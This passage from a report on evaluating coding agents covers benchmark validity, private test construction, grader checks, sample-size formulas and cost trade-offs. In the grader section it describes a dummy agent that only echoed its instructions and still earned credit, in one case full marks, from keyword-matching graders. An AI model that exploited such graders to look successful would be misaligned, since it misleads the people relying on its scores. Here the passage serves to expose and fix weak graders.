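| All of SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

A private codebase is most like the last two rows, where the predictions are better than guessing but far from the limit. Ge and colleagues call these predictions a coarse first estimate. A new request also has no reference solution or tests to rate, and using only the description and the codebase lowers the AUC on new tasks from 0.845 to 0.797 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.750 to 0.735 on SWE-Bench Pro.

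The high figures for new pairs are little help in choosing between close rivals. The simple guess ignores the agent and still reaches 0.852 on these pairs, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. The formula also puts the agent with the higher ability ahead on every task, so it could not have predicted that GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would disappear on private code. It can help a team estimate success rates and identify requests that are likely to fail, but it can't show that a codebase suits one model better than another.

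Adding the two abilities has the same drawback for scaffolds, because it assumes that the better scaffold for one model is better for all. Liu and colleagues found significant reversals on the SWE-bench leaderboard. An additive formula still explained 98.9% of the variation in their scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula fitted 16 numbers to only 20 scores. Ge and colleagues expect the split to work less well as developers train models for particular scaffolds. Their method also can't predict how an entirely new model will perform, and buyers are often considering one.

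Predicting a new pair's ability can reduce the number of tasks needed to test it. Ge and colleagues started from the predicted ability, then repeatedly chose tasks with about a 50% predicted chance of success, because those reveal the most about ability. Before the pair had run any tasks, their estimate was as accurate as one from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage disappeared by roughly 40 tasks.

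Task features can also show whether a public benchmark resembles a team's work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks in three ways: how widely each change spreads through the codebase, how much of it is new code, and how central the affected code is (for example, how many other modules depend on it). Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, even when both consisted of bug fixes. All six agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out and touched less central code. A team that often edits shared core modules can therefore expect a lower success rate than the published score. The team can calculate the same measures for its own changes, but only after they are finished.

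### Testing models on your own changes

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of how to evaluate and run these systems, recommends building a test from a team's own work. The review also rates the evidence for this advice as the thinnest in its chapter on benchmark validity. The case for it rests mostly on examples of public rankings that failed to carry over. The procedure has six steps:

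1. Decide which kinds of work you want to delegate, and draw a random sample of recent accepted changes of those kinds. Restore the codebase to its state just before each one.
2. Give the agent the request in the developer's original words, as Jha and colleagues did at Meta.
3. Try the grader on known answers. The accepted change should pass, and so should a valid solution built another way. An empty change and a plausible wrong one should fail.
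4. Use the scaffold your developers use, and give every model the same tools, internet access, time and token budget. Record all the versions.
5. Run every model on every task at least three times.
6. Compare the models task by task.

The second and third steps can conflict. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes an automatic system that builds such tests for groups of teams at Meta. It gives agents the title and summary of a finished change, and a language model compares their work with the original. Engineers reviewed 58 of the model's verdicts and judged five wrong. In all five, the model had rejected work for lacking a detail that the description never mentioned, such as the values in a fixed list. Rewriting the description would make it less realistic, so it is better to stop grading details that a careful programmer couldn't have inferred.

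Graders can also be too lenient. Jarmak tested one benchmark with a dummy agent that only repeated its instructions. Some graders gave it credit, and one gave it full marks because the words the grader searched for were in the prompt. The Meta grader accepted every original change and rejected every empty one in a check on 142 tasks, but it also passed 8% to 28% of patches that contained only the first half of the changed files.

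Where a codebase has no usable tests, a language model can grade solutions against written criteria. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) puts the cost at about half a cent per solution. All the models being compared need the same grader. In related benchmarks at Meta, grader models from two companies ranked the agents identically, but one gave scores about 11.5 points higher.

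Liu and colleagues advise teams to decide before the test how to count runs that produce no output. In the Meta comparison, 10% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7% of GPT-5.5's produced none. GPT-5.5 led by 5.3 points when these runs counted as failures and by 3.9 points on tasks where both models produced a patch.

Repeated runs protect against flukes. In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a single task. After three runs of each, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

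With one run per model, the McNemar test is the right comparison. With several runs, the team should average each model's results on each task and then analyse the differences between those averages. Running fifty tasks three times reduces the noise between runs, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks or add new kinds of work. The gain in precision can still be large. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), using ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

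### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks depends on how often the two models disagree as well as on the gap between them. If ψ is the share of tasks that exactly one of them solves and δ is the true difference in success rate, a test with one run per model needs about

n = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

tasks. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

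Adjacent entries at the top of SWE-bench Verified typically get different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, so ψ = 0.122. Detecting a difference of 5 points requires n = (0.685 + 0.290)² / 0.0025, or about 380 tasks. Detecting a difference of 10 points requires n = (0.685 + 0.281)² / 0.01, or about 93. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a slightly simpler formula that gives about 375 and 88.

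| Tasks on which the models disagree | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 380 | 93 | – |
| 20% | 625 | 154 | 37 |
| 30% | 938 | 233 | 56 |

The first row has no entry for 20 points because the gap can't be larger than the disagreement. Harder tasks often produce more disagreement. In Cuadron and Gupta's test of successive requests, one pair of models disagreed on 18% of the chains and another pair on 37%. A team can estimate the disagreement rate on its own tasks with a small pilot.

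Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with online calculators. Many of these calculators assume that each model faces different tasks, and users then shrink the answer to allow for the overlap. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028.

In the Meta results, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.9 points, but Shahidi and colleagues reached that precision only by combining 552 tasks from five groups of teams. The interval implies that the two models had different outcomes on about 19% of the tasks, and at that rate the formula gives a required sample of about 540 tasks. In one group with only 42 tasks, GPT-5.5 trailed by 4.8 points because GPT-5.4 alone solved three tasks and GPT-5.5 alone solved one.

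### What a team with 50 tasks can conclude

Many teams will have far fewer than 380 suitable changes. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), a benchmark of work in company codebases, has 43 tasks. If two models disagree on 12.2% of tasks, a 50-task test will produce about six disagreements, and one model has to solve all six for the difference to be significant. Even if the better model solved every task they disagreed on, a test of this size would detect its lead only about 58% of the time.

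Suppose the six tasks split four to two. The leader is then 4 points ahead, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +14 points. The team can't tell which model is better or conclude that they are equal, but it has reason to doubt that either is 20 points better. If the models disagreed on 30% of tasks, 50 tasks would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 21 points, so a small test can distinguish a strong model from a much weaker one.

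Fifty tasks also give a rough success rate. A model that solves 35 of them has a true rate between 56% and 81% on similar work. Reading the failures may be more useful than either number, since they can reveal a missing build rule or an unclear convention that the team can fix for every model.

A significant result from a small test probably exaggerates the gap, because only unusually large leads reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 500 test items and a true difference of 2 points. The test would detect this difference only a quarter of the time, and the significant results would show an average lead of about 4 points.

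### Paying for a small difference

When the test can't distinguish between two models, cost and review time are better grounds for choosing. Jarmak suggests dropping any option that another matches or beats on both accuracy and cost, and including failed runs and retries in the cost.

For the remaining options, the useful figure is the price of one extra success. Suppose model A costs $4 more per request than model B and succeeds 4 points more often. Over 100 requests, the team pays $400 more for four extra successes, or $100 each. If each of A's changes also takes three minutes longer to review, and a reviewer's time costs $80 an hour, the price rises to $200. A is worth it only if a failed request costs the team more than $200, or two and a half hours of work at the same rate. A 4-point lead measured on 50 tasks might be due to chance, so B is the sensible default.

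Small gains can cost much more than this. If points on CursorBench 4.0 represent whole tasks, moving Claude Opus 5.5 from its third-highest effort setting to its best one cost about $525 per extra success.

### Objections to private tests

Private tests go out of date quickly. As models improve, more of the tasks are solved by every candidate, and Liu and colleagues recommend collecting new ones regularly. A team that keeps adjusting its prompts to raise its score also gradually fits them to the test tasks. Jarmak's answer is to set some tasks aside before the adjustments begin and use them only for the final comparison. New tasks make results harder to compare with last year's, so a team should rerun its current model alongside any new candidate.

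Outsiders can't check the tasks. Meta's tasks contain internal code, so Shahidi and colleagues can't release them. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) objects to CursorBench because nobody outside Cursor can rule out a choice of tasks that favours Cursor's own agent. Secrecy matters less when a team is only choosing a model for itself, but flaws in its tasks can then go unnoticed. When engineers at Meta reviewed 30 tasks that had passed the automatic checks, they rated six as poor.

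The way a team selects tasks can also determine which model wins. Meta's system revises a benchmark until the models assumed to be stronger score higher, and only then accepts it. The benchmark's agreement with that ranking is therefore no evidence that the ranking is correct. Shahidi and colleagues tested the finished benchmarks on models they hadn't used to build them, and the newer GPT model scored higher than the older one. That result is reassuring about the method, but a buyer would have expected the same order without a private test.

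Accepted changes written by an agent introduce a similar bias because the sample leaves out many of that agent's failures, as Meta's Harvest benchmark does. A grader that compares new work with the merged version may also reward that agent's habits. The team can reduce the bias by recording who or what wrote each change, adding changes written by people and requests the agent failed to complete, and checking whether the ranking stays the same across these groups.
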